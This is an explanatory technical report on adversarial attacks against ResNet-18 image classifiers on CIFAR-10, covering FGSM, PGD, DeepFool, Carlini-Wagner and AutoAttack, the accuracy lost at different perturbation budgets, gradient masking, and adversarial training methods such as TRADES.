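# Adversarial examples against ResNet-18 and similar image classifiers on CIFAR-10: the loss of accuracy and the layers involved

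## The classifier, the images and the perturbation

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a classifier mislabels it while a person still sees the right class. For example, a network that correctly labels a photograph as a frog may label it a truck after changes to the pixels that are too small for a person to notice.

Much of the research on adversarial examples uses ResNet-18, an image classifier with 18 layers of weights, and CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny labelled photographs. Both are small enough that researchers can train many copies of the network, attack them in different ways and examine them layer by layer. They want to know how much an attack reduces accuracy and whether the damage arises in particular layers.

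### The images

Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton made CIFAR-10 by labelling part of a larger collection of 80 million tiny images. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. The ten classes, which do not overlap, are airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. The test set has 1,000 images of each class, so random guessing scores about 10%, and one percentage point of accuracy equals 100 images.

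Each image is a list of 3,072 numbers, made up of a red, a green and a blue value for each of its 1,024 pixels. Each value is stored in one byte, as an integer from 0 to 255. Researchers usually divide the values by 255 to scale them to between 0 and 1.

### ResNet-18 from pixels to class scores

ResNet-18 is a convolutional network. A convolutional layer holds a set of filters. Each filter is a small grid of weights, typically 3 by 3, that covers all the channels of the input (a colour image has three). The layer slides each filter across its input and, at each position, multiplies the weights by the values underneath and adds up the products. Each filter produces one grid of numbers, which is a channel of the output, so a layer with 64 filters outputs 64 channels. A filter with a stride of 2 moves two positions at a time, which halves the width and height of the output. A layer's outputs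 for an image are called the image's features at that layer.

Batch normalisation follows each convolution. It turns every value z in a channel into γ(z − μ)/σ + β, where μ and σ are the channel's mean and standard deviation, and γ and β are numbers that the network learns. During training, μ and σ come from the current batch of images. In normal use they are fixed averages, so the operation only scales and shifts each channel. A ReLU then replaces negative numbers with zero.

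What sets a residual network apart is how it groups these operations. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, built their networks from blocks that compute

y = x + g(x),

where x is the block's input and g consists of two convolutions, each with batch normalisation, and a ReLU between them. A second ReLU follows the addition. The path that carries x around g is the shortcut. He and colleagues introduced it because very deep networks without shortcuts did worse than shallower ones even on their own training images. If the best thing an extra block can do is nothing, training only has to push g towards zero.

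Shortcuts hardly affect accuracy at 18 layers. On ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million larger training photographs in 1,000 classes, they reduced the error of an 18-layer network only from 27.94% to 27.88%, although it learned faster with them. They reduced the error of a 34-layer network from 28.54% to 25.03%. When an attacker changes x by a small amount d to create an adversarial example, the sum x + g(x) changes by d + g(x + d) − g(x). The shortcut passes d on unchanged, and the change in g can add to it or cancel part of it.

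An image first enters the stem, a single convolution with 64 filters. Four stages follow, each with two residual blocks, and they have 64, 128, 256 and 512 channels. The first block of stages 2, 3 and 4 begins with a convolution of stride 2. In these blocks x doesn't have the same shape as g(x), so the shortcut includes a 1 by 1 convolution that resizes it. After stage 4 the network averages each of the 512 channels over all positions, and a final linear layer computes ten class scores as weighted sums of these averages. The network predicts the class with the highest score. The 18 in the network's name refers to the stem, the sixteen convolutions inside the blocks and the linear layer, and excludes the three convolutions on the shortcuts.

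In this report, "early layers" means the stem and stage 1, "middle layers" means stages 2 and 3, and "late layers" means stage 4 and the final linear layer.

The weights are spread very unevenly over these parts. PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.resnet*, the most familiar implementation, gives 11,689,512 weights for the version with 1,000 classes. With ten classes, the final layer is smaller and the total falls to about 11.2 million. Holocron, another software library, lists the same figure. The counts below include the learned parameters of batch normalisation. The last two columns give channels × height × width for a CIFAR-10 image in the two versions of the network described in the next paragraphs.

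| Part | Weights | Share | Output, small-image version | Output, ImageNet version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stem | 1,856 (ImageNet version: 9,536) | under 0.1% | 64 × 32 × 32 | 64 × 8 × 8 |
| Stage 1 | 147,968 | 1.3% | 64 × 32 × 32 | 64 × 8 × 8 |
| Stage 2 | 525,568 | 4.7% | 128 × 16 × 16 | 128 × 4 × 4 |
| Stage 3 | 2,099,712 | 18.8% | 256 × 8 × 8 | 256 × 2 × 2 |
| Stage 4 | 8,393,728 | 75.1% | 512 × 4 × 4 | 512 × 1 × 1 |
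| Final linear layer | 5,130 | under 0.1% | 10 scores | 10 scores |

ResNet-18's later layers have far more parameters than its early ones because the number of channels doubles whenever the feature map halves in width and height. This keeps the amount of computation per layer roughly constant but gives each convolution four times as many parameters. Retraining the early layers adjusts about 150,000 parameters, compared with 8.4 million for stage 4, so any comparison between layers has to account for this difference.

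### Two networks under one name

Kaiming He and colleagues designed ResNet-18 for ImageNet, where the input is 224 pixels wide. Its stem applies 7 by 7 filters with a stride of 2, then a pooling step that keeps the largest value in each 3 by 3 window, also with a stride of 2. Together these shrink each side of the image by a factor of four before the first block. The whole network shrinks each side by a factor of 2⁵, or 32, as *No More Strided Convolutions or Pooling* (2022) notes. This reduces an ImageNet image to a 7 by 7 grid of positions and a CIFAR-10 image to a single position.

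Many researchers use a version of ResNet-18 adapted for small images, with 3 by 3 filters and a stride of 1 in the stem and no pooling after it. OpenMMLab's *Source code for mmpretrain.models.backbones.resnet_cifar* is one published implementation. For a CIFAR-10 image, the feature map stays at 32 by 32 through stage 1 and is 4 by 4 at the end of stage 4.

Shrinking the image less in the first layers improves accuracy. In *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (2024), reducing the stride of the first convolution from 2 to 1 raised ResNet-18's accuracy on Tiny ImageNet, whose images are 64 pixels wide, from 50.45% to 58.93% with the same training. Researchers still adapt the stem to the image size. *One Loop, Two Gains* (2026), a study of how to train with few labels, does so to avoid shrinking the image too much in the early layers.

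In the ImageNet version, small images also leave much of stage 4 unused. Three of the stage's four main convolutions read a grid of one position, so only the central weight of each 3 by 3 filter multiplies a real value, and the other eight multiply the zeros that pad the border. The remaining convolution reads a 2 by 2 grid and uses four of its nine filter positions. In total, only about 1.3 million of the 8.3 million weights in these four convolutions are applied to the image's features.

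Layer studies use both versions, and the stage numbers do not correspond. Siddiqui and Breuel (2021), in *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, took ResNet-18 from PyTorch's library and kept the architecture identical across datasets, so they used the ImageNet version on 32-pixel images. Stage 1 of that network works on an 8 by 8 grid, which the small-image version reaches only in stage 3. The ResNet-18 of Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?*, lies in between, with stage outputs 16, 8, 4 and 2 positions wide. Findings about "stage 1" in different papers may therefore concern quite different kinds of features.

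ResNet-20 differs from ResNet-18 in more than depth. Kaiming He and colleagues designed it for CIFAR-10, with three stages of 16, 32 and 64 channels. It has 0.27 million weights, about a fortieth as many as ResNet-18, and it misclassified 8.75% of the test images. Sun and colleagues use the same name for a much wider network with 64, 128 and 256 channels.

### Loss, gradient and budget

Training a network requires a loss, which is a number that measures how wrong the network's output is. The usual method converts the ten class scores into probabilities that add up to 1 and defines the loss as −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct class. The loss is about 0.1 if p is 0.9 and about 4.6 if p is 0.01.

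The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights tells how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight, and training repeatedly moves the weights in the direction that lowers it. An attacker can do the same calculation with the roles exchanged. The weights stay fixed, and the gradient with respect to the input, written ∇ₓL, gives one number for each of the 3,072 pixel values: how fast the loss rises as that value rises. For a small perturbation δ, the change added to the pixels, the new loss is approximately

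L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + δ · ∇ₓL.

So the attacker knows which way to push every value. The algorithms that exploit this are the subject of the next section.

The size of δ depends on the norm used to measure it. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, and the ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest norm δ may have. On CIFAR-10 the usual budget is an ℓ∞ norm of 8/255, so each colour value may move by at most 8 of its 256 levels, or about 3% of the range. A pixel with red, green and blue values of 120, 64 and 200 can become anything from (112, 56, 192) to (128, 72, 208), which allows 17 whole-number values per colour and 4,913 colours in total. An attack may change every pixel by this much at once. If it moves all 3,072 values in an image by the full 8/255, the ℓ2 norm is about 1.74, so a budget in one norm can't be used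 directly as a budget in the other.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attack can use the network's weights and gradients, while a black-box attack has to work without them. *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (2021) distinguishes several kinds of black-box attack. The attacker submits images and receives the class scores in a score-based attack, or only the final label in a decision-based attack. In a transfer attack, the attacker trains a substitute network and attacks it with full access, hoping that the same images will fool the target. Studies of layers mostly assume white-box access, because examining layers requires access to the network's internals anyway.

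Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after an attack with a stated method and budget. Sun and colleagues measured 92.24% clean accuracy and 4.9% robust accuracy at 8/255 for a ResNet-18 trained in the ordinary way. Measured robust accuracy depends on the attack as well as the network. It is an upper limit on the true value, because a better attack may find harmful perturbations that the first one missed within the same budget.

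### The discovery of adversarial examples

Security researchers were working on the problem before it became famous in image recognition. Spammers disguised their words to get past filters, and malware writers disguised their files. *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), a 2013 conference paper later posted online, showed how to do this systematically against neural networks and support vector machines, an older type of classifier. The method follows the gradient of the classifier's output towards "legitimate" and pulls the altered sample back to the limit whenever it goes beyond a set distance from the original. The paper demonstrated this on handwritten digits and on malware hidden in PDF files, where an attacker can add content but cannot safely remove any. It also distinguished attackers with perfect knowledge of the classifier from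 those who must train a substitute, and these two cases were the forerunners of white-box and transfer attacks.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), and later work such as *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) credits the group with observing them first. They looked for the perturbation with the smallest ℓ2 norm that would make a network choose a particular wrong class, while keeping all pixel values between 0 and 1. For every image and every network they tried, they found such a perturbation that was hard to see. In one demonstration, the image classifier AlexNet labelled a series of slightly altered photographs "ostrich".

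Random noise is far less harmful than adversarial perturbations. On handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 1, which left the digits hardly readable, and the classifier still got 51% right. Perturbations of about 0.06, aimed at a particular network, reduced that network's accuracy to 0%. The altered digits also fooled other networks, including ones trained on different images, between 2% and 87% of the time, depending on the pair of networks.

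Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that such small changes matter because deep networks behave too much like plain weighted sums. Earlier guesses had blamed the networks' nonlinearity. In a sum over n inputs whose weights have an average size of m, shifting each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the sum by εmn, which is about 96m when n = 3,072 and ε = 8/255. Shifts of the same size with random signs mostly cancel, and if the weights are all of similar size they typically move the sum by less than 2m. No single input has to change much, because thousands of small shifts all move the sum in the same direction.

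Goodfellow and colleagues turned this argument into a fast attack and tested it on CIFAR-10 and other data. A convolutional network misclassified 87.15% of the altered images and assigned its wrong answers an average probability of 96.6%. Their ε of 0.1 is not comparable with today's perturbation budgets because they had rescaled the images to a standard deviation of roughly 0.5.

These first papers also examined which layers to perturb during training. Szegedy and colleagues trained a small digit classifier on adversarial examples and saw an improvement only when they also perturbed the outputs of its internal layers; perturbing the higher layers seemed to help most. Goodfellow and colleagues, with a different attack and different networks, usually did better by perturbing the input. When they perturbed internal layers whose outputs had no upper limit, training made those outputs so large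 that the perturbation no longer mattered. They called the results on whether to perturb the input or the internal layers inconsistent.

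## How attacks find a perturbation and how far accuracy falls

An attacker with a fixed budget ε searches for a perturbation δ, of size at most ε, that makes the network's answer wrong. No formula solves this optimisation problem for a network like ResNet-18, so every practical attack only approximates the best δ. Measured accuracy therefore varies greatly with the choice of attack. At a budget of 8/255, the same ordinary ResNet-18 can keep 21% accuracy under a quick attack and 0% under a more thorough one.

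### One step along the gradient

The fast attack that Goodfellow and colleagues introduced is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. It relies on the approximation given earlier, in which a small perturbation raises the loss by δ · g, where g is the gradient ∇ₓL. This sum has one term, δᵢgᵢ, for each pixel value, and the attacker can choose each δᵢ separately. Under an ℓ∞ budget the best choice is to move every value by the full ε, upwards where gᵢ is positive and downwards where it is negative:

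x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL).

The attacker then clips the result to keep all pixel values between 0 and 1. If the approximation holds, the loss rises by ε(|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|). The attack needs only one gradient computation per image. Under an ℓ2 budget, the best single step is εg/‖g‖₂, which concentrates the change on the values with the largest gradients.

The earlier argument about thousands of small aligned shifts can now be put into numbers. Suppose that all 3,072 gradients have a size of 0.01 and that ε is 8/255. When every change follows the sign of its gradient, the loss rises by

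3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96.

With random signs, the typical total grows only with the square root of the number of values:

√3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.017.

The aligned perturbation is about 55 times as effective as the random one, although both change every pixel value by the same amount. If the network initially gave the correct class a probability of 0.9, the aligned perturbation would reduce it to about 0.34, while the random one would typically leave it between 0.88 and 0.92.

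Random noise is also a poor substitute for adversarial images in training. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits after randomly adding or subtracting ε at every pixel. It still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM images, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without the noise. They pointed out that random noise lowers the loss in many cases.

FGSM finds the worst perturbation exactly for a purely linear classifier, but ResNet-18 is only piecewise linear. Its ReLUs divide the space of possible images into regions, and within each region every class score is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined the straight line from an image to its FGSM version and found that it crosses many such regions. FGSM directions also tended to cross them more densely than random directions do. The paper treats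 this as a refutation of Goodfellow's linear explanation. It does rule out the network behaving as one weighted sum across the whole budget, but the sign of the gradient can still be a good starting direction. In practice, the gradient changes along the line, so the one computed at the original image stops being accurate.

### Many small steps

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, deals with this by recomputing the gradient after every small step. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack. It works as follows:

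1. Add to each pixel value a random number between −ε and ε, so that the search starts at a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move every value by a small step α along the sign of its gradient.
4. Clip any value that is now more than ε from its original back to the limit, and keep all values between 0 and 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.

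For example, with a budget of 8 levels, a red value of 120 can rise to at most 128. If it has reached 127, another step of 2 gives 129, and clipping returns it to 128. If the gradient at that pixel later changes sign, the next step lowers the value to 126. FGSM takes only one step, so it can't make this kind of correction. PGD takes more computation, however, and with 20 steps, often written PGD-20, it needs 20 gradients per image.

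The loss has many local maxima within the budget. To test whether PGD gets stuck in poor ones, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The runs ended at clearly different perturbations, roughly at right angles to each other, but their final losses were almost the same, with no extreme outliers. In shorter experiments with 20 runs per image, the loss levelled off after a small number of steps.

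From this they conjectured that no attack using only gradients of the loss will find much higher maxima than PGD does, though they acknowledged that isolated, much higher maxima could exist. The conjecture also depends on the gradients being informative and on a higher loss meaning a more successful attack, and these conditions do not always hold.

In *SDM*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) give an example where the second condition fails. They altered one image in two ways, both within 8/255. In one version, the correct class had a probability of 30.25% and the runner-up 20.24%, so the network still answered correctly, with a loss of 1.196. In the other, the correct class had 34.74% but a wrong class had 57.45%, so the attack succeeded with a lower loss of 1.057. The usual loss depends only on the probability of the correct class. An attack can lower that probability and still fail if it spreads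 the rest over so many wrong classes that none overtakes the correct one.

### The smallest change that works

DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack look for the smallest perturbation that changes the network's prediction, rather than starting from a fixed budget. They usually measure the perturbation's size in the ℓ2 norm.

DeepFool builds on a case with an exact solution. A linear classifier with two classes computes f(x) = w · x + b and chooses the class by the sign of f. The shortest route to the boundary, where f = 0, runs at right angles to it. As the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) sets out, the perturbation is

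r = −f(x) w / ‖w‖₂²,

and its length is |f(x)| / ‖w‖₂. If f(x) is 2 and w has a length of 10, a perturbation of length 0.2 reaches the boundary.

In a network with ten classes, nine boundaries separate the correct class from the others, and all of them are curved or bent. DeepFool uses the gradients at the current image to approximate each boundary as flat, then moves the image to the nearest flat boundary. It repeats this with new gradients until the label changes. The result lies almost exactly on the real boundary, so the attack lengthens the perturbation slightly, for example by a factor of 1.02, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes. The original paper, *DeepFool* (2015), states that the method is greedy and may miss the smallest perturbation, although the ones it finds are very small in practice.

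Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner's attack of 2017 treats size and success as two parts of a single quantity to minimise. In its simplest form this is

‖δ‖₂² + c · max(z_y − z_k, 0),

where z_y is the score of the correct class for the altered image and z_k is the highest score of any wrong class. The first part keeps the perturbation small. The second is positive as long as the network answers correctly, and becomes zero once a wrong class draws level. The attack tries several values of c to find the best balance, which makes it slower than PGD. It uses the scores directly, so it keeps working when the network is so confident that the gradient of the usual loss has almost vanished. With it, Carlini and Wagner broke defensive distillation, an early defence that had seemed effective.

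Minimum-distance attacks give robust accuracy for every perturbation budget ε at once. If an attack finds the smallest successful perturbation for each image, robust accuracy at ε is the share of images for which that perturbation is larger than ε.

### AutoAttack

PGD requires the tester to choose a step size, a number of steps and a loss, and a poor choice makes a network look more robust than it is. Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced AutoAttack in 2020 to remove these choices. It runs four attacks with fixed settings, and an image counts as robust only if all four fail:

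- APGD-CE is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size as it goes and maximises the usual loss, the cross-entropy.
- APGD-DLR works in the same way but uses the gap between the correct class's score and the best wrong one. It divides this gap by another difference between scores, so multiplying all the scores by a constant makes no difference.
- FAB looks for the smallest successful perturbation by moving towards approximated boundaries, as DeepFool does, while staying close to the original image.
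- Square Attack changes randomly chosen squares of the image and keeps a change if it helps. It needs only the network's scores and no gradients.

The second loss addresses the kind of failure Liu and colleagues describe, and Square Attack covers networks whose gradients are useless to an attacker. The standard version runs APGD-DLR and FAB in targeted form, trying to make the network predict particular wrong classes.

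Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to re-test more than 50 defended networks. They measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers in all but one case, often by more than ten percentage points, according to *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review of how researchers test robustness. AutoAttack still misses some adversarial examples, and Talluri cites a later attack that did better on 16 of 20 defended networks.

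### Accuracy at different budgets

A ResNet-18 with standard training classifies about 95% of the unaltered CIFAR-10 test images correctly. The network in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) got 9,497 of 10,000 right. Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, reached 95.09% with theirs and then measured its accuracy under three attacks at four ℓ∞ budgets:

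| Budget | FGSM | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean images) | 95.09% | 95.09% | 95.09% |
| 1/255 | 62.42% | 57.86% | 27.78% |
| 2/255 | 47.46% | 8.94% | 2.21% |
| 4/255 | 34.76% | 0.14% | 0.10% |
| 8/255 | 21.11% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Accuracy is close to zero at 2/255, a quarter of the usual budget, and practically zero at 4/255. Even at 1/255, AutoAttack changed the prediction for 71% of the images that the network had classified correctly. A change of 1/255 is one brightness level, the smallest difference that an 8-bit image file can store. Goodfellow and colleagues had argued that a classifier should ignore anything smaller than the precision of its input, but changes very near that limit can fool an ordinary ResNet-18.

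The resulting accuracy is well below the 10% that random guessing would score, because the attacker pushes each image away from its correct class. A budget of 8/255 is too large for comparing undefended networks, because nearly all of them score zero there and differences appear only at 1/255 or 2/255.

Other networks and datasets show the same weakness. In Hou and Liu's tests, AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of WideResNet-28-10, a much larger residual network, from 95.37% to 25.18% at 1/255 and to 2.01% at 2/255. At 2/255, PGD-20 reduced ResNet-18's accuracy from 75.42% to 5.20% on CIFAR-100 and from 60.40% to 5.03% on Tiny ImageNet.

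Attacks can also succeed without access to the model's gradients or weights. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) tested three score-based attacks, including Square Attack, on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images at a budget of 0.1, or 25.5/255. All three succeeded on 100% of the images against an undefended ResNet-18. That budget is about three times the usual 8/255, so the result is weak evidence of how well these attacks work at the usual budget.

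Hou and Liu did not include random noise in their comparison, but the linear example suggests that noise within 8/255 would reduce an ordinary ResNet-18's accuracy only slightly. Mądry and colleagues' measurements also support this. They found that the loss dips halfway between two perturbations found by PGD, but is still considerably higher there than at a random point within the same limit. Neither the example nor the measurements tested ResNet-18's accuracy under noise, but they do show why a network can still classify images from a noisy camera and yet fail completely under an attack of the same size.

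### Confidence in the wrong answer

After a successful attack, the network often assigns high confidence to its wrong answer, as in Goodfellow and colleagues' early CIFAR-10 experiment. The level of confidence depends on the type of network. In their attacks on handwritten-digit classifiers, with the same limit on perturbation size, average confidence in wrong answers was 79.3% for a one-layer classifier and 97.6% for a deeper network.

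In *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how evenly a six-layer convolutional network spread its probabilities across classes under attack. They used entropy, −Σ pₖ log pₖ, which is zero when one class has all the probability and about 2.3 when ten classes share it equally. With standard training, the network tended to be confident when it was wrong. They illustrate this with probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, which have an entropy of about 0.11. A network trained by reinforcement learning, with random guesses and rewards for correct ones, stayed less certain even when it was wrong. They illustrate this with probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, which have an entropy of about 1.09.

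The classifier's final confidence in the wrong class also depends on the attack. PGD normally runs all its steps even if the label changes early, and each further step can increase the probability of the wrong class. DeepFool stops just beyond the boundary, where the correct class and a wrong one are almost equally probable. A system that rejects uncertain answers might therefore catch many DeepFool images but accept most PGD images.

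### How a weak test misleads

PGD and AutoAttack reduce both Hou and Liu's ResNet-18 and the wider network to 0.00% accuracy at 8/255. Under FGSM, ResNet-18 keeps a fifth of its accuracy and the wider network keeps only 8.42%, so testing with FGSM alone would overstate the robustness of both and make ResNet-18 look more robust than the wider network. FGSM takes one large step in a direction that is reliable only near the original image, and for some images that step misses the regions where the network makes mistakes.

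PGD can also be a weak test. At ε = 1/255 it left 57.86% accuracy, 30 points more than AutoAttack did, and was barely stronger than FGSM. Its step size may be the reason. If the step α is larger than ε, as with the common step of 2/255 and a budget of 1/255, clipping sends almost every value in the perturbation to one of its two limits at every step. The attack then jumps between these limits and cannot make fine adjustments.

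A one-step attack is an even more misleading test when the network was trained on one-step attacks. Such a network may suddenly lose its robustness to PGD while still resisting the one-step attack, a failure called catastrophic overfitting. Lin (2025), in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, observed it in the ninth pass through the training images at a budget of 16/255. Lin attributes it to "pseudo-robust shortcuts", which let the network resist the training attack without becoming robust in general.

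Catastrophic overfitting is one form of gradient masking, in which the gradients fail to guide an attack to harmful perturbations that still exist. Gradients can be uninformative because they are almost zero or change direction over very short distances, or because the network behaves randomly or contains an operation without a useful derivative. In 2018, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner showed how common the problem was by breaking seven defences from that year's ICLR conference whose apparent robustness depended on it.

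Several simple checks can reveal gradient masking. They work because a stronger attack, or a larger budget, should never leave more accuracy:

- An attack with many steps should do at least as well as one with a single step.
- A white-box attack should do at least as well as one that transfers images from another network or uses only the scores.
- Accuracy should fall steadily as the budget grows and reach zero when the budget is large enough to erase the image.
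- Additional steps, random restarts or a different loss should not reduce accuracy much further.
- Random sampling should not find adversarial examples where a gradient attack has failed.

Talluri also recommends the first-order stationarity condition. For an ℓ∞ attack this is ε‖g‖₁ − (x′ − x) · g, where g is the gradient at the altered image x′. It is zero when every pixel value has moved by the full ε in the direction of its gradient, so a large value means that the attack stopped too early. However, it is also zero when the gradient is zero, and in that case the attack has not begun to make progress.

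### A ResNet-18 that seemed to keep 46%

In June 2026, Zou and colleagues reported a result that appears to contradict all these figures. Their ResNet-18, with standard training and 91.56% clean accuracy, still classified 46.08% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly after 250 steps of PGD with an ℓ2 budget of 7. They attributed this robustness to the architecture, suggesting that deeper networks with residual connections learn smoother representations.

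Zou and colleagues scaled the pixels to between 0 and 1 and applied the perturbation before normalising the images. A budget of 7 is very large in these units, so the units do not explain the result. The budget allows an average change of about 32 brightness levels in every colour value, four times the usual ℓ∞ budget. That is enough to turn a low-contrast image, one whose values have a standard deviation of less than 0.126, into uniform grey.

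Every perturbation within an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 has an ℓ2 norm of at most 1.74, so it also lies within an ℓ2 budget of 7. Hou and Liu's ResNet-18 had 0% accuracy at 8/255, so it must also have 0% accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 7. Zou and colleagues trained a separate ResNet-18 with different settings, but that hardly explains why its accuracy was 46 points higher at this ℓ2 budget, which is about four times 1.74.

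The ℓ2 attack seems to miss perturbations that exist, even though it takes 250 steps of size 0.3 and would need only 24 in a constant direction to reach the edge of the budget. In Zou and colleagues' tests on their smaller, six-layer network, an ℓ∞ attack at 16/255 reduced accuracy to 0.29%. Its perturbations cannot exceed an ℓ2 norm of 3.48, but the ℓ2 attack left accuracy at 14.26% with a budget of 3.5 and 5.00% with a budget of 7. The ℓ2 attack therefore missed adversarial examples that lay within both budgets.

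Some of the four supervised versions of ResNet-18 were "pretrained", meaning they had already learned from other images. Two of the four also trained on FGSM examples with a perturbation budget of 3/255.

| ResNet-18 version | Accuracy on training images | Clean test accuracy | Accuracy under ℓ2 PGD, ε = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With FGSM examples | 99.35% | 90.84% | 28.47% |
| Standard | 99.91% | 91.56% | 46.08% |
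| Pretrained, with FGSM examples | 99.97% | 95.56% | 56.96% |
| Pretrained, standard | 99.99% | 95.94% | 67.61% |

Training on adversarial examples lowered the accuracy under attack in both pairs, although it should make a network more robust. The better a network fitted its training images, the more robust it appeared. This pattern would be expected if very confident networks give the attack very small gradients. The gradient of the usual loss shrinks in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability of the correct class, so it nearly vanishes when p is almost 1. An ℓ2 attack divides the gradient by its length, so in theory it can still take a full step. But attack software often includes a small constant to avoid division by zero, and when the gradient is smaller than that constant, the step becomes far too short. An ℓ∞ attack is less affected because it uses only the signs of the gradient.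 Zou and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it fits both their table and the difference between their ℓ2 and ℓ∞ results.

The pretrained standard network also fails one of the usual checks, which is that a white-box attack, using the network's own gradients, should lower accuracy more than images made to fool another network. The white-box attack left it with 67.61% accuracy, while images made to fool the pretrained network with FGSM training left it with only 58.02%. The 46% network passes this check, since images made to fool the other networks lowered its accuracy less than images made to fool it directly.

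Zou and colleagues knew that gradients can mislead an attack, which is the subject of their paper. Their reinforcement-learning version of the six-layer network kept 55.77% accuracy under PGD but only 16.71% under APGD-CE, and they concluded that the training hides harmful perturbations without removing them. They ran AutoAttack only on the six-layer network, not on ResNet-18. Even those results are odd, because at a stated budget of 7, the lowest accuracy that any part of AutoAttack reached on the standard network was 11.6%, although PGD had already reached 5.00%. The 46.08% is therefore a loose upper limit on that ResNet-18's accuracy under a working attack, and the true value is probably close to zero.

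## How much accuracy adversarial training restores

Adversarial training trains a network to classify images that an attack has perturbed. When ResNet-18 is trained this way on only the CIFAR-10 training images, its accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 rises from zero to between 44% and 52%, but its accuracy on clean images falls by roughly 9 to 15 points. Much larger networks that are also trained on millions of artificial images reach about 75% under the same attack.

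### One step of training

Ordinary training looks for weights that give a low average loss on the training images. Mądry and colleagues replaced the loss on each image with the highest loss that any perturbation within the budget can cause:

min_θ E[ max_{‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε} L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ].

Here θ stands for the weights, f_θ for the network, y for the correct class and E for the average over the training images. The maximisation inside the brackets is the attacker's problem from the previous section, and training approximates it with an attack such as PGD. Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, use typical settings, with which one training step works like this:

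1. Take a batch of 128 training images.
2. Hold the weights fixed and run ten steps of PGD on every image, with a budget of 8/255 and a step size of 2/255.
3. Give the network the perturbed images with their original labels, and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights.
4. Move the weights slightly in the direction that lowers this loss, then discard the perturbed images.

One pass through the 50,000 images, called an epoch, takes 391 such steps, and training lasts 100 epochs. The attack has to compute a new perturbation each time an image is used, because the weights have changed and the old perturbation may no longer cause an error. Researchers can also apply step 4 to only some of the layers, as several experiments on the role of layers do.

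A training step with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one, according to Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. A single FGSM step would take far less, but it can lead to the catastrophic overfitting described earlier. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), a WideResNet-28-10 trained with FGSM at 4/255 kept 61.58% accuracy under AutoAttack. Training with FGSM at 8/255 gave 84.89% clean accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy.

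### TRADES

TRADES, the best-known variant of adversarial training, is based on splitting a network's error under attack into two parts, as Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) did in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. The natural error is the share of unaltered images that the network misclassifies. The boundary error is the share that it classifies correctly but that a permitted perturbation can cause it to misclassify.

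TRADES gives each part its own term in the loss, which *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) writes out. For a single image it is

L(f_θ(x), y) + β · KL(p(x′) ‖ p(x)),

where p(x) and p(x′) are the network's class probabilities for the clean and the perturbed image. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and is zero when they are identical. The first term rewards correct answers on clean images. The second rewards giving the same answer after the perturbation, whether or not that answer is correct, and β sets its weight. The attack used in training looks for the x′ that makes the second term largest.

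In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained ResNet-18 with plain adversarial training and with TRADES. Plain adversarial training left a natural error of 17.1% and a boundary error (the share of images classified correctly until attacked) of 36.2%, compared with 20.3% and 32.1% for TRADES. TRADES therefore had 3.2 points lower clean accuracy and 0.9 points higher robust accuracy, which is worthwhile only if attacks are very common.

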